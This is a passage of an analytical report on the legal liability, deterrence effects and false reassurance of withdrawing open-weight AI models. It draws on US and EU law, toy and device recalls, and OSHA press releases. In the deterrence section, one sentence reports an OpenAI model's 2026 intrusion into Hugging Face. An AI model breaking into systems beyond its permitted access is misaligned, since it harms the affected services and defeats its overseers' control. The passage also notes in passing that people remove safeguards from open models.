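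The rule protects the developer in the March case, because the developer withdrew the model after that child fell ill. But if the developer claims that it couldn't have taken the model down earlier, the child's lawyers may use the April withdrawal to show that it could. The developer can avoid this by conceding the point. Courts have also disagreed about what counts as a protected measure. Some have admitted a company's internal investigation of an accident, because finding a fault doesn't fix it.

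In the June and September cases, Rule 407 doesn't exclude evidence of the withdrawal, because the withdrawal came before those injuries. The committee that amended the rule in 1997 explained that it covers only changes made after the event that produced the damages in the case. The Minnesota Legislature publishes a similar comment on that state's own rule.

The developer could argue that Federal Rule of Evidence 407 also applies in the June case, though the argument would probably fail. The rule's current wording refers to measures that would have made "an earlier injury or harm" less likely, and the withdrawal would have prevented the earlier injury in March. But the drafters adopted that wording in 2011 as part of a style revision that they didn't intend to change any results, and the 1997 explanation clearly supports the opposite reading.

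A judge in the June case can still exclude evidence of the withdrawal under Rule 403 if the danger of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value as evidence. If the jury hears about the withdrawal, it may help either side, because it shows that the developer knew of the fault by April and did something about it.

State courts have their own versions of the rule, and some give less protection. According to *§ 13.07 Strict Liability Cases*, the California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* that the state's rule doesn't apply to strict liability claims. It reasoned that a large corporation worried about its image and future lawsuits would fix the problem anyway. Minnesota's courts have rejected that view. *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures; Notification of Defect* of the Texas Rules of Evidence makes a manufacturer's written notice to a purchaser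 about a defect admissible to prove the defect. Whether someone who downloads a free model is a "purchaser" is debatable, but a paying customer of the hosted version clearly is. An email admitting a defect to that customer could be the child's strongest evidence.

### When a withdrawal puts hosts on notice

Another host can't be expected to know about a fault just because a page has disappeared from somebody else's website. Runway's "planned deprecation" of Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, gave the people running mirrors no information about a danger. A host learns much more from a message that identifies the file, describes the fault and links to the copy. The developer can also include the file's digital fingerprint, which the host can use to find identical copies under other names. The fingerprint won't match the September version, because fine-tuning changes the file.

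In the United States, even a detailed message may not make the host liable. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that this protection continues after the service learns that the material is harmful. The court feared that services would otherwise delete anything that attracted a complaint. If a court accepted that model weights are "information" under Section 230, the mirror's host could probably ignore the April notice without becoming liable for the June injury.

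A host faces more legal risk when it runs the model itself, because the child's lawyers could argue that the dangerous answer came at least partly from the host's own service. Section 230 also doesn't cover a host's own design choices. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), an appeals court allowed a claim to proceed that a speed display in the Snapchat app had encouraged reckless driving.

Section 230 does not shield hosts from intellectual property claims, and a host that ignores a valid copyright complaint can lose a separate legal protection. It therefore has more reason to act on a complaint that a mirror infringes copyright than on one that the model poisons children. This may explain why developers send copyright notices, as Meta did after the LLaMA leak. Such a notice works only if the mirror has no licence, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all.

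European law gives notice more weight. Under the Digital Services Act, a host loses its exemption from liability if it knows that it is storing illegal content and doesn't act promptly. A notice counts as knowledge if a careful host could see from it, without detailed legal analysis, that the content is illegal. The April notice shows that the model is dangerous, which doesn't necessarily make it illegal. The host would find it much harder to claim it didn't know if the file contained malware or if a regulator had ordered its removal.

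### The new European rules on defective products

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product, whether people download it or use it through the cloud, and names AI developers among the manufacturers. American courts are still working out whether software is a product. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it will apply to products placed on the market after that date. Products placed on the market earlier stay under the previous directive, from 1985.

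Not every country will be ready by the deadline. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's implementing bill had still not reached parliament five days before it. Victims normally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, so an Austrian child might have to wait for the national law.

Liability under the new directive is strict, and it covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property unless the property is used only for work. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, notes that consumers will also be able to claim for lost data. Only natural persons can claim, so a company that loses its files to ransomware can't. A person whose likeness appears in a fake nude can't claim for the invasion of privacy alone. Those victims must rely on other laws. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability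 directive but withdrew it, and Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the resulting gaps with a member of the European Parliament. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that lawmakers were split in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back.

The directive can still apply to a developer that publishes weights for free. It excludes free and open-source software only when the software is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university group that publishes a model for research would normally be exempt. The company in the example sells a hosted version of the same model, so a court would probably regard the free download as part of its business. The company might also argue that weights are mere information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. This argument seems weak because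 the directive treats "AI systems" as software, though it doesn't mention weights by name.

The developer is considerably worse off in the June case under these rules than under American negligence law. The dosage fault was already in the model when the developer published it. The directive has no general exemption for a manufacturer that later stops supplying a defective product, and the victim doesn't have to show that the manufacturer knew about the defect. Victims can generally bring claims for ten years after the product goes on the market. The clinic's carelessness doesn't reduce what the developer owes the child, although the developer may be able to recover some of the money from others.

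The developer's best reply is that it never placed the June clinic's copy on the market. That holds if each downloaded copy is a separate product, because the mirror supplied this one, but not if all identical copies are one product, which the developer placed on the market in January. The directive was plainly drafted with a single manufacturer supplying its own software in mind, and it doesn't resolve which interpretation is correct.

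Control matters most for faults that appear after release. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably didn't exist when it placed the product on the market. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software, missing safety updates or a substantial modification within its control. The directive treats a product as within the manufacturer's control while the manufacturer can still supply updates. A hosted model clearly meets that test until it is shut down, but an ordinary file of weights on a clinic's computer doesn't, because the developer can't update it unless the clinic chooses to install a new version.

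European courts can also hear evidence of the withdrawal in all three cases. When they assess whether a product is defective, they must consider any recall or other safety intervention, including one by the manufacturer. Under the directive's recitals, such an intervention doesn't by itself create a presumption of defect. Developers who issue a corrected model have slightly firmer protection, since the directive's main text bars courts from finding a product defective solely because a better version exists. But a court can order a developer to disclose relevant documents, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. A vague public notice is therefore unlikely to keep the internal reasons for a withdrawal out of court.

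The directive's rules are less strict for hosts than for developers. A platform that only connects traders and consumers may become liable if it appears to be supplying the product itself and, when the victim asks, fails to identify a responsible business within a month. This rule applies to platforms where consumers make contracts with traders, so it is a poor fit for a copy that a volunteer uploads for free.

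### Modified copies and licences

The developer would like to blame the injury on the hobbyist, who removed the model's warnings in September. In California, this defence works only if the change was so extraordinary that the developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen it, according to the jury instruction quoted in CLM's *California Product Liability Resources*. People often remove safeguards from open-weight models, so the developer could probably have foreseen this change. The developer would have a better argument if the change had introduced the fault, because the victim must still show that something was wrong with the original model. In this example, though, the original model produced the wrong dose, and removing the warnings only made it easier to believe.

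Under the EU directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. The September hobbyist gave the model away, so he or she probably isn't liable under this rule. A software company that had built the modified model into a medical app would be liable. In either case, the original developer remains liable for the original dosage fault if the child can prove that it helped cause the illness.

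Suppose the original model gave correct doses and the fine-tuning corrupted them. The developer would say the defect arose later, outside its control. But "control" in the directive includes modifications by others that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to", and the *Apache License 2.0* expressly gives everyone permission to modify the files and distribute the result. A court might therefore treat every stranger's version as a modification the developer has authorised. That would be surprising, and a court could avoid it by requiring consent to the particular change. Under the recitals, merely failing to prohibit a component doesn't amount to consent, but an open licence actively gives permission. Until a court decides, any company that publishes weights commercially under such terms runs a real risk of being liable for other people's modifications.

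The licence also determines what a withdrawal can change. Because Apache 2.0 is irrevocable, the developer can't truthfully send a copyright takedown notice against mirrors that follow the licence's terms. If the licence counts as consent to modifications, the developer can't take that back either. If the licence instead let the developer end it for safety reasons, and the developer did so, later copies would be unauthorised. The developer could then ask hosts to remove them as infringing, and could argue more convincingly that it had nothing to do with the June mirror or the September version.

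Few published models have a licence of that kind. Meta can end a user's Llama 3.2 licence for breach, for instance, but that right wouldn't apply to a clinic that keeps to the terms. The Stable Diffusion 1.5 licence reserved a right to update the model electronically and asked users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. A victim might cite this as evidence that the developer kept control, even though there was no technical way to update people's copies.

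A power to revoke can count against the developer too. If the developer could have ended the licence in April and didn't, the child's lawyers will ask why. Revocation affects the clinic's liability less than one might expect. Using an unlicensed copy infringes copyright, but copyright law exists to protect authors, so the infringement doesn't show that the clinic was careless with a patient. The April notice is much better evidence of carelessness.

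Most open licences also disclaim responsibility for harm. Such a clause may limit what the clinic can recover from the developer, but the child never agreed to it. The EU directive bars manufacturers from using a contract to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person.

### When the user intends harm

Developers withdraw many models because of deliberate misuse rather than users' mistakes. If a criminal uses a remaining copy to attack a hospital, the criminal is plainly liable but may be anonymous or unable to pay damages. In the United States, a deliberate crime by someone else often breaks the chain of causation between the developer and the victim, unless the crime was foreseeable. A developer that withdrew a model because criminals were using it will struggle to argue that the next such crime was unforeseeable. It can still argue that by then it had done what a reasonable company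 would do.

The EU directive doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party contributed to the harm, and its recitals give the example of an attacker exploiting a security flaw. But the victim must first show that the product was defective. A smart lock that burglars can open is defective because it is less safe than its owner was entitled to expect. It is much less clear that the ability to write malicious code makes a general-purpose model defective, since a competent programmer has other tools that can help with that.

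### Whether to withdraw quietly

A developer's lawyers may worry that a withdrawal looks like an admission of fault, but it need not increase the damages the developer pays if it prevents enough injuries. Suppose the developer expects ten more serious injuries if it leaves the faulty model up, with damages of $1 million for each case it loses. It expects to lose 40% of the cases, because it would be knowingly supplying a dangerous model, and so to pay $4 million. If a withdrawal reduces the injuries to four, the developer would pay no more than that even if it lost every case.

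If so many copies remain that the withdrawal reduces the injuries only to nine, withdrawing leaves the developer worse off once its chance of losing each case rises above about 44%. The more copies remain, the less legal risk a withdrawal removes, and the more the developer has to consider how it will look in court.

Staying silent also carries legal risk. The developer in the example learned of the fault from a complaint about the March injury, and that complaint will exist whether or not it withdraws the model. A plaintiff who sued OpenAI in May 2026 alleges that the company failed to respond to four notifications about suicide, according to Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm*. This is only an allegation, but a plaintiff has a better story for a jury if the evidence shows that the company ignored warnings than if it shows that the company acted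 on them.

There is more reason to worry about what the developer writes, because Rule 407 protects measures but doesn't clearly protect the explanation that comes with them. A suit from November 2026 shows how readily plaintiffs use a company's own warnings. Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

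The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws much of its introduction from the defendants' own statements. It cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% risk that AI's future goes very badly, and Anthropic's warning in its share offering filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs agree with these warnings, writing that "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." A day after they filed, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

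The suit seeks an injunction rather than damages, so even a victory wouldn't establish that such warnings make a company liable for a particular injury. The warnings are also very general, and a notice explaining that one model gives children ten times the safe dose would be far more useful to someone suing over that dose. But companies can't avoid all such statements, since securities law requires them to tell investors about serious risks.

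Companies can also be sued for being too cautious. In September 2026, plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which they said harmed paying subscribers, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). A developer that withdraws a model on its own makes no such agreement. Rivals that plan to withdraw similar models together should take legal advice first.

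A developer with a serious fault to report is probably better off describing it in the notice. The notice may hurt the developer in a case like the March one if a court admits it, but it helps in the later cases. It is evidence that the developer warned people, it makes it harder for the clinics to plead ignorance, and in Europe it may oblige hosts to act. A vague notice has none of these benefits. Legislatures could make the choice easier by extending Rule 407's protection to safety notices, so that a victim could use one to show what a clinic or host knew but not to prove that the model was defective.

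## Whether a withdrawal deters other risky releases

Deterrence can work without any change in norms. A company that sees a rival pull a model and suffer serious consequences may decide not to publish a similar one, even if it sees nothing wrong with doing so. Those consequences could include liability for injuries, fines, lost business and bad publicity.

### The decision to publish weights

Suppose a developer can either publish a model's weights or host the model and sell access to it. Some of the benefit of publishing lasts whatever happens later, such as the attention the launch attracts and the engineers who learn to use the company's tools. Call this *b*. The rest, *s*, ends with a withdrawal, for instance income from support contracts. Let *q* be the probability of a withdrawal, *p* the penalty that comes with it, and *h* the value of a hosted release. A developer that considers only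 its own gains and losses publishes the weights if

*b* + (1 − *q*)*s* − *qp* > *h*.

In an invented example, *b* = 10, *s* = 40 and *h* = 35. If nobody withdraws the model, publishing is worth 50, which is 15 more than hosting. Without a penalty, the developer loses 40 if the model is withdrawn, so it publishes as long as *q* is below 15/40, or 0.375. With a penalty of 100, it loses 140, and the threshold falls to 15/140, or about 0.107.

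Residual copies weaken deterrence because they protect *b*. If people still use copies of a withdrawn model, its developer keeps much of the reputation and influence it hoped to gain. The table holds the total benefit of publishing at 50 and varies only how much of it the developer keeps after a withdrawal.

| Benefit that survives (*b*) | Benefit that ends (*s*) | Publishes if *q* is below, with no penalty | Publishes if *q* is below, with a penalty of 100 |
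|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.375 | 0.107 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 40 | 10 | Always publishes | 0.136 |

Without a penalty, leaks can eliminate deterrence. In the last row, even if withdrawal is certain, the developer is left with 40, more than the 35 it would get from hosting. With a penalty of 100, leaks hardly matter, because the penalty is most of what the developer stands to lose and mirrored copies don't offset it.

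Another company's withdrawal can change a developer's estimate of *q*. Suppose it raises the estimate from 0.05 to 0.08, with a penalty of 100. A developer with *h* = 35 still publishes, but one with *h* = 40 switches to hosting because 0.08 exceeds its threshold of about 0.071. A single withdrawal should mostly affect developers who were nearly indifferent between publishing and hosting. It could deter some of them even if the best-known open-weight companies continue to publish.

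Other developers also learn about *p* from a withdrawal, and they may conclude that it is low. Neither Microsoft nor Runway suffered any visible penalty after deleting WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5. A developer that had feared worse consequences could have become less worried about having to withdraw its own model.

### When publishing becomes a protection

So far we have assumed that *q* is the same for every model, but an authority chooses which models to pursue. Officials with a small staff have good reason to focus on hosted models, because an order against published weights takes as much work and achieves less. If developers notice this, they have a reason to publish their weights.

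Suppose a developer values hosting its model at 55 and publishing it at 50, so it would normally host. The authority shuts down 20% of hosted models of this kind, and their developers lose the full value. It withdraws only 2% of published models, and their developers lose 40 but keep 10. Hosting is now worth 0.8 × 55, or 44, while publishing is worth 10 + 0.98 × 40, or 49.2. The authority has therefore caused the developer to publish a model it would otherwise have hosted.

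A larger penalty strengthens the developer's incentive to publish a model rather than host it. If any withdrawal also brings a penalty of 100, hosting is worth 24 and publishing 47.2. The advantage of publishing grows from 5.2 to 23.2 because the developer is ten times as likely to pay the penalty if it hosts. If the authority pursued hosted and published models alike 20% of the time, publishing would be worth 2 less than hosting, with or without the penalty.

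American policy in 2026 looked somewhat like this. In June the Commerce Department's restrictions led Anthropic to disable two hosted models. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in early August the government was still only considering a ban on open-weight models. Export law also excludes software that is already published. One episode is far too little to estimate *q*, but a cautious company lawyer could have concluded that publishing a model's weights carried less legal risk than hosting it.

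An authority can avoid rewarding publication by penalizing the release itself rather than a refusal to withdraw the model. A developer fined for publishing weights without a required test owes the money whether or not anyone later tries to retrieve the copies. The authority has to prove what the developer did before release, and surviving copies don't make that harder. A request for withdrawal under the EU AI Act is a weaker deterrent, because a developer that promptly complies avoids the fine for refusing. To penalize that developer, the Commission would have to fine it for breaching another duty under the Act.

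### How firms react when an authority names one of them

The best evidence that publicity about one firm changes the behaviour of others comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces fined above an unannounced cutoff, which was $40,000 or $45,000 depending on the region. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this cutoff as a natural experiment. Where the cutoff was $40,000, a workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, except that it is more likely to appear in the local newspaper. If workplaces near the first then become safer than those near the second, publicity is the likely reason.

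An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), sets out the calculation. When a fine was just above the cutoff, later inspections of workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres found 0.45 fewer violations on average. But OSHA applied its rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives about 1.7 fewer violations for each press release OSHA issued. The comparison workplaces averaged 2.36 violations, so this is a fall of 73%. The improvement appeared at once and lasted for the three years Johnson examined. Workplaces in other sectors didn't improve, however close they were.

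The published paper estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. The draft's figure was at least 40, so the number depends a lot on the method, but by either estimate publicity would take a regulator much less effort than inspections.

Much of this could apply to AI. Leading developers are few and follow the same news, so they are probably at least as aware of each other as two factories in the same town. A withdrawal might also influence other developers without eliminating a single copy, just as a press release can affect neighbouring factories without undoing the original violation.

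Two features of the OSHA policy are harder to reproduce. First, the press releases described specific violations of existing rules and gave the fines, so a manager who read one knew what to fix. Runway's "planned deprecation" gave other developers no comparable information. Second, the improvement depended on workers. *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that workplaces in areas with strong unions became safer after a press release, while those in areas with weak unions didn't improve. Johnson's explanation is that bad publicity gives employees leverage, which they can use only if they have bargaining power. AI researchers with scarce skills have plenty of bargaining power, but some of them want their employers to publish more weights.

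Financial penalties matter as well as publicity. Johnson cites 2005 research by Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward on US Environmental Protection Agency inspections. Inspections that ended in a fine substantially reduced violations across the state, while those without a fine had no detectable effect. A withdrawal with no further consequence for the company is more like an inspection without a fine.

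Studies of corporate crime give less reason for optimism than the OSHA results. Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016), in *What Works?*, combined 80 results from 58 studies. Among strategies used alone, only regulatory policy, as opposed to laws or punitive sanctions, significantly deterred companies, and even that result wasn't consistent. Schell-Busey and colleagues favour a responsive approach, in which regulators mix persuasion and punishment according to how a company behaves, and this is very different from a single dramatic takedown.

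### What customers and rivals do

Customers can impose a penalty even when the authorities don't. In 2007 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission recalled an unusually large number of toys, almost all from China, mostly because of lead. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2012) found that manufacturers' sales of the types of toys they had recalled fell relative to sales of their other toys. Manufacturers with no recalls also lost sales.

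In their working paper, Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009) estimate the first loss at about 30%. Firms without recalls sold about 25% fewer infant and preschool toys at Christmas 2007 than two years earlier. Because the 25% figure is a comparison over time, something else could have contributed to the drop, although book sales were flat and video game sales rose strongly. The recalls removed very little from the shops, since 78% of the recalled toys were no longer actively selling. Customers were reacting to what they learned from the recalls about toys in general, and withdrawing an AI model while copies remain in circulation could in principle have the same effect.

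Whether losses like these deter anyone depends on who bears them. If customers punish the whole industry for one company's mistake, a company gains less by being careful. Share prices suggest investors did distinguish between the firms. An index of companies with recalls fell 25.6% between May and the end of 2007, against 7.6% for companies without them, according to NBER's *The Consumer Response to the 2007 Toy Recalls* (2009). The careful firms still lost value over something they hadn't done, which might give an industry a reason to police its members.

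Parents avoided the toys because lead could poison their own children. A business that uses an open model to write software has no similar reason to drop it when a stranger uses the same model to attack a hospital. Customers are therefore much more likely to punish a developer for a model that hurts its users, such as through malware in the file or wrong medical doses, than for one that helps criminals hurt other people.

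Rivals may respond to a withdrawal by speeding up their own releases. Ball, Macher and Stern (2019), in *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response*, studied medical device recalls in the United States between 2003 and 2015. Firms submitted a new, incrementally improved device to the FDA every 160 days on average. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between observations) in a firm's own recalls was associated with submissions 75 days later. An increase of one standard deviation in competitors' recalls was associated with submissions 42 days sooner. For major new devices, the overall estimates were in the same direction but weren't statistically significant.

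After Guidant recalled several implanted heart defibrillators in 2005, it took six years to submit a new one for approval, while its main competitors, Medtronic and St. Jude Medical, soon submitted new models. Guidant's delay isn't clear evidence of caution, because its engineers may have been busy with repairs. Its competitors evidently saw an opportunity, but they weren't necessarily reckless, since a new device might have been safer than the recalled one. Ball and colleagues found the strongest response to recalls in markets with few competitors, and advanced AI fits that description quite well.

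This response can cancel out deterrence. Suppose a rival's withdrawal raises a developer's estimate of *q* from 0.30 to 0.40, with no penalty. With the original values, the threshold is 0.375, so the developer stops publishing. But if the rival's former users would add 5 to *s*, the threshold rises to 20/45, or about 0.44, and the developer still publishes. This assumes the users want weights. If they would be just as happy with a hosted service, *h* also rises by 5 and the threshold falls to 0.33.

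### Certainty and severity

An authority that wants to deter developers can try to make withdrawal more likely or more painful. In *Deterrence*, a review of research on criminal punishment, Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect on homicides. In Florida, offending didn't fall detectably at 18, when adult courts take over and punishments become much harsher.

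To deter people, a penalty must be unpleasant as well as certain. In one experiment that Nagin discusses, people who owed court fines were much more likely to pay when they faced an imminent threat of even a short time in jail. The penalty was modest by the standards of criminal law, but unpleasant and very likely to follow if they didn't pay.

The release decision gives a separate reason to prefer a more certain withdrawal to a larger penalty. If a withdrawal makes the developer lose *s* = 40 plus a penalty of *p* = 100, a 5% chance of withdrawal gives an expected loss of 7. Doubling the penalty raises this to 12. Doubling the chance of withdrawal raises it to 14, because the developer also loses *s* twice as often.

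Nagin's evidence mostly concerns individuals who commit street crimes, often on impulse. A large company has lawyers and accountants who can estimate an expected loss, so it may respond more to the severity of a penalty than a teenager stealing a car does. But a million-dollar fine does little to deter many of the people who upload modified models, because they use anonymous accounts that nobody can trace. Much of the material that hosts most want to remove comes from such accounts.

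Uploaders of risky models are very unlikely to have them removed. Stokel-Walker reported that Hugging Face took down one model but left many similar ones up, and an uploader who followed the case could reasonably have concluded that the model's name was what got it removed. A host that checked every new upload against its policy would probably deter more people than one that occasionally punished an uploader harshly and publicly, even if the first host only deleted the file.

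### The open-weight releases of late 2026

Companies kept publishing powerful models in the months after Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The French company Mistral launched the trillion-parameter Large 4 in early October. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral offered hosted access first and planned about three weeks of testing with developers, security specialists and government authorities before publishing the weights. It published them at the end of the month. On December 1, Amazon (2026) published the weights of Ergo, which it ranked first among American open-weight models on all seven coding tests it reported.

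These releases don't show that deterrence failed. The companies may have judged their models safe enough that a withdrawal was unlikely. The recent withdrawals also gave them little reason to worry, because those cases involved hosted models or files that outsiders had modified. A list of releases also leaves out every model that a company withheld, weakened or decided to host.

Mistral's three weeks of hosted access are consistent with a fear of having to withdraw the model, since it could still have shut the model down during that time. The delay also had a commercial use. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral spent the three weeks on further training, which raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence. Mistral also says the final version refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it measured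 among open models. These refusals will matter less once somebody removes the safeguards.

The companies' sales arguments suggest that each withdrawal of a hosted model can increase demand for models that nobody can take away, which raises the benefit of publishing one. Amazon says customers told it that open weights "put them in control of their AI". Mistral argues that security teams shouldn't have to depend on closed providers, which may refuse legitimate requests or change their policies. A customer that lost Fable 5 for two weeks in June has an obvious reason to find these arguments persuasive.

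Public statements are a poor guide to whether a withdrawal deterred anyone, because a developer that admitted holding back a model over what had happened to a rival would imply that its own model was risky too. OpenAI's stricter launch rule followed its own trouble with a hosted model, so it is weak evidence about open releases.

Researchers could look for better evidence in how developers release models. If a withdrawal deters other risky releases, developers of similar models should afterwards move towards hosting their models instead of releasing copies, and do so more than developers of unrelated models. Johnson's method, which needs a cutoff, would be harder to apply. The EU AI Act has a suitable one, since it presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a certain amount of computation. But developers know this cutoff and can plan their training to stay below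 it, whereas employers didn't know OSHA's.

### Deterring useful releases

A penalty that discourages dangerous releases can also discourage good ones. Udinmwen reports that an open Chinese model, GLM-5.2, helped contain an OpenAI model's 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. Z.AI, which developed GLM-5.2, had no reason to consider that benefit when it decided whether to publish. Developers receive only part of the value of an open model, so a penalty that looks modest to a regulator may stop a release that would have done far more good than harm.

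The loss depends on how accurately the authority chooses which models to withdraw. Suppose two of every ten models that a developer finishes are dangerous, and the authority would withdraw 30% of dangerous open models and, by mistake, 3% of harmless ones. With a penalty of 100 and the original values, the developer hosts a model instead of publishing it when the probability of withdrawal exceeds 0.107. A developer that can tell the two kinds apart therefore publishes the eight harmless models and hosts the two dangerous ones, as the authority wants. If the authority withdrew 15% of harmless models instead, the developer would host all ten.

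Many developers can't be sure whether a model is dangerous. In the first case, such a developer faces an average withdrawal risk of 8.4% and publishes everything, including the dangerous models. Publishing a dangerous model is worth only 8 to it, while hosting the same model is worth 35, so it would pay up to 5.4 per finished model for a test that reliably identified the dangerous ones. Without the penalty, publishing a dangerous model would be worth 38, so the developer would publish it anyway and the test would be worth nothing to it. Encouraging developers to test before release may be the most useful effect of a credible penalty.

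### Developers in other countries

An authority can deter only developers it can penalize. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, China has embraced open-weight models, and researchers say this is narrowing its gap with the United States. In Amazon's own comparison, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, ahead of Ergo at 74.2 and the closed Claude Opus 5.5 at 71.3. If an American penalty had kept Ergo off the market, anyone who wanted an open model that does well on this test could have used Kimi.

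Suppose three developers, one in each of Europe, the United States and China, can build equally dangerous models, and each has a 50% chance of publishing the weights. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 87.5%. If the EU reduces the European developer's chance to 10%, the overall chance falls only to 77.5%. If all three governments achieve the same reduction, it falls to about 27%. The benefit of acting alone may be even smaller, because the other two developers could gain customers in the European company's absence, as the makers of medical devices apparently did.

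The EU has some reach over foreign developers because its rules apply to any company that places a model on the European market. A company that sells hosted access or support there has income to lose. One that wants only the prestige of a popular download has much less at stake, because it keeps that prestige after the withdrawal. European enforcement is therefore likely to deter Mistral more than a Chinese competitor with few European customers, even if their models are equally dangerous.

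## How a withdrawal can give false reassurance

When a developer announces that it has withdrawn a dangerous model, some people will assume that the model is gone. If that leads them to take less care while criminals keep running copies, they could be less safe than if the developer had done nothing.

A withdrawal could falsely reassure people who defend against misuse. Suppose a bank began phoning customers back before large transfers because criminals were using a voice-cloning model to impersonate customers. If the bank stops the calls after reading that the model was withdrawn, a criminal who kept a copy will find the fraud easier than before the withdrawal.

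After a withdrawal, people choosing a model might believe that somebody has checked the ones still on offer. A clinic that sees a host remove one medical model for giving wrong doses may skip its own tests on another, assuming the host would have removed that one too if it were faulty. Lawmakers or voters might believe that the withdrawal has dealt with most of the problem and lose interest in a stronger measure, such as compulsory testing.

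No published study seems to have measured any of these reactions to the withdrawal of an AI model. The closest evidence concerns medicine bottles, cigarette lighters, news headlines and climate policy, so it applies only by analogy.

### How far defenders would have to relax

In the invented example at the start, closing the hosted service reduced attempts from 100 to 55 a month and successes from 10 to 5.5. If defenders then relax, the success rate rises, and the benefit disappears once the rate reaches about 18.2%, because 55 attempts then produce 10 successes again.

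Whether relaxed precautions would cancel the benefit of withdrawing the model depends on how many targets relax and how well their precautions were working. Suppose attempts succeed 10% of the time against targets that stay careful and at a rate *R* against those that relax. If a share *x* of targets relax, the overall success rate is 0.10 + *x*(*R* − 0.10). About 82% of targets would have to relax to cancel the benefit if *R* is 20%, but only about 20% would if *R* is 50%.

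Even 20% seems high, because a target would relax for this reason only after hearing of the model, taking precautions because of it and then hearing about the withdrawal. If only 10% of targets fit that description, attempts against them would have to succeed about 92% of the time to cancel the withdrawal's benefit. A smaller lapse is more plausible and would still reduce the benefit. At an overall success rate of 12%, the 55 attempts would produce 6.6 successes, so the withdrawal would prevent 3.4 a month instead of 4.5.

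When a withdrawal stops fewer attempts, a much smaller rise in the success rate can cancel its benefit. If 95 of the 100 attempts continue, a success rate of 10.5% is enough.

The benefit of a withdrawal is also easier to lose when people drop a precaution that protected them against other threats. The bank's phone calls stop human impersonators as well as cloned voices. Suppose the same targets face another 1,000 attempts a month by other means, of which 10% succeed. Before the withdrawal, 110 attempts of all kinds succeeded each month. Afterwards there are 1,055 attempts a month, so the benefit is gone once the overall success rate reaches 10.4%. It is therefore more worrying if a bank responds to news about one model by dropping a general precaution than if it drops a filter built for that model alone.

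### Safety caps and lighters

In 1972 the FDA required child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other drugs. The economist W. Kip Viscusi argued in 1984 that the rule had backfired through a "lulling effect". Aspirin poisonings among young children continued on their existing trend, but poisonings of children under five by other painkillers, which the rule did not cover at first, rose from 1.1 per 1,000 in 1971 to 1.5 in 1980. Higher sales did not explain 47% of that rise, according to the passage quoted in Wichita Liberty's *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous*. Viscusi's estimate was 3,500 extra poisonings a year, which the blog mistakenly describes as deaths.

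Viscusi's explanation was that some parents left the caps off because the bottles were hard to open, while others thought they were childproof and stopped keeping them out of reach. A parent who stops locking the medicine cabinet exposes a child to everything in it, including bottles with ordinary caps. This is the same kind of spillover as with the bank's cancelled phone calls.

Later evidence favors the caps more. The CDC, the US public health agency, reported a 65% fall in aspirin ingestions. Viscusi thought aspirin poisonings were falling anyway, so this doesn't refute him. The agency's figures for unregulated products are harder for him to explain, because emergency visits barely rose, from 3.2 to 3.3 per 1,000 children. If parents had become careless in general, one would expect a larger increase, though such a broad category could hide a rise in painkiller poisonings.

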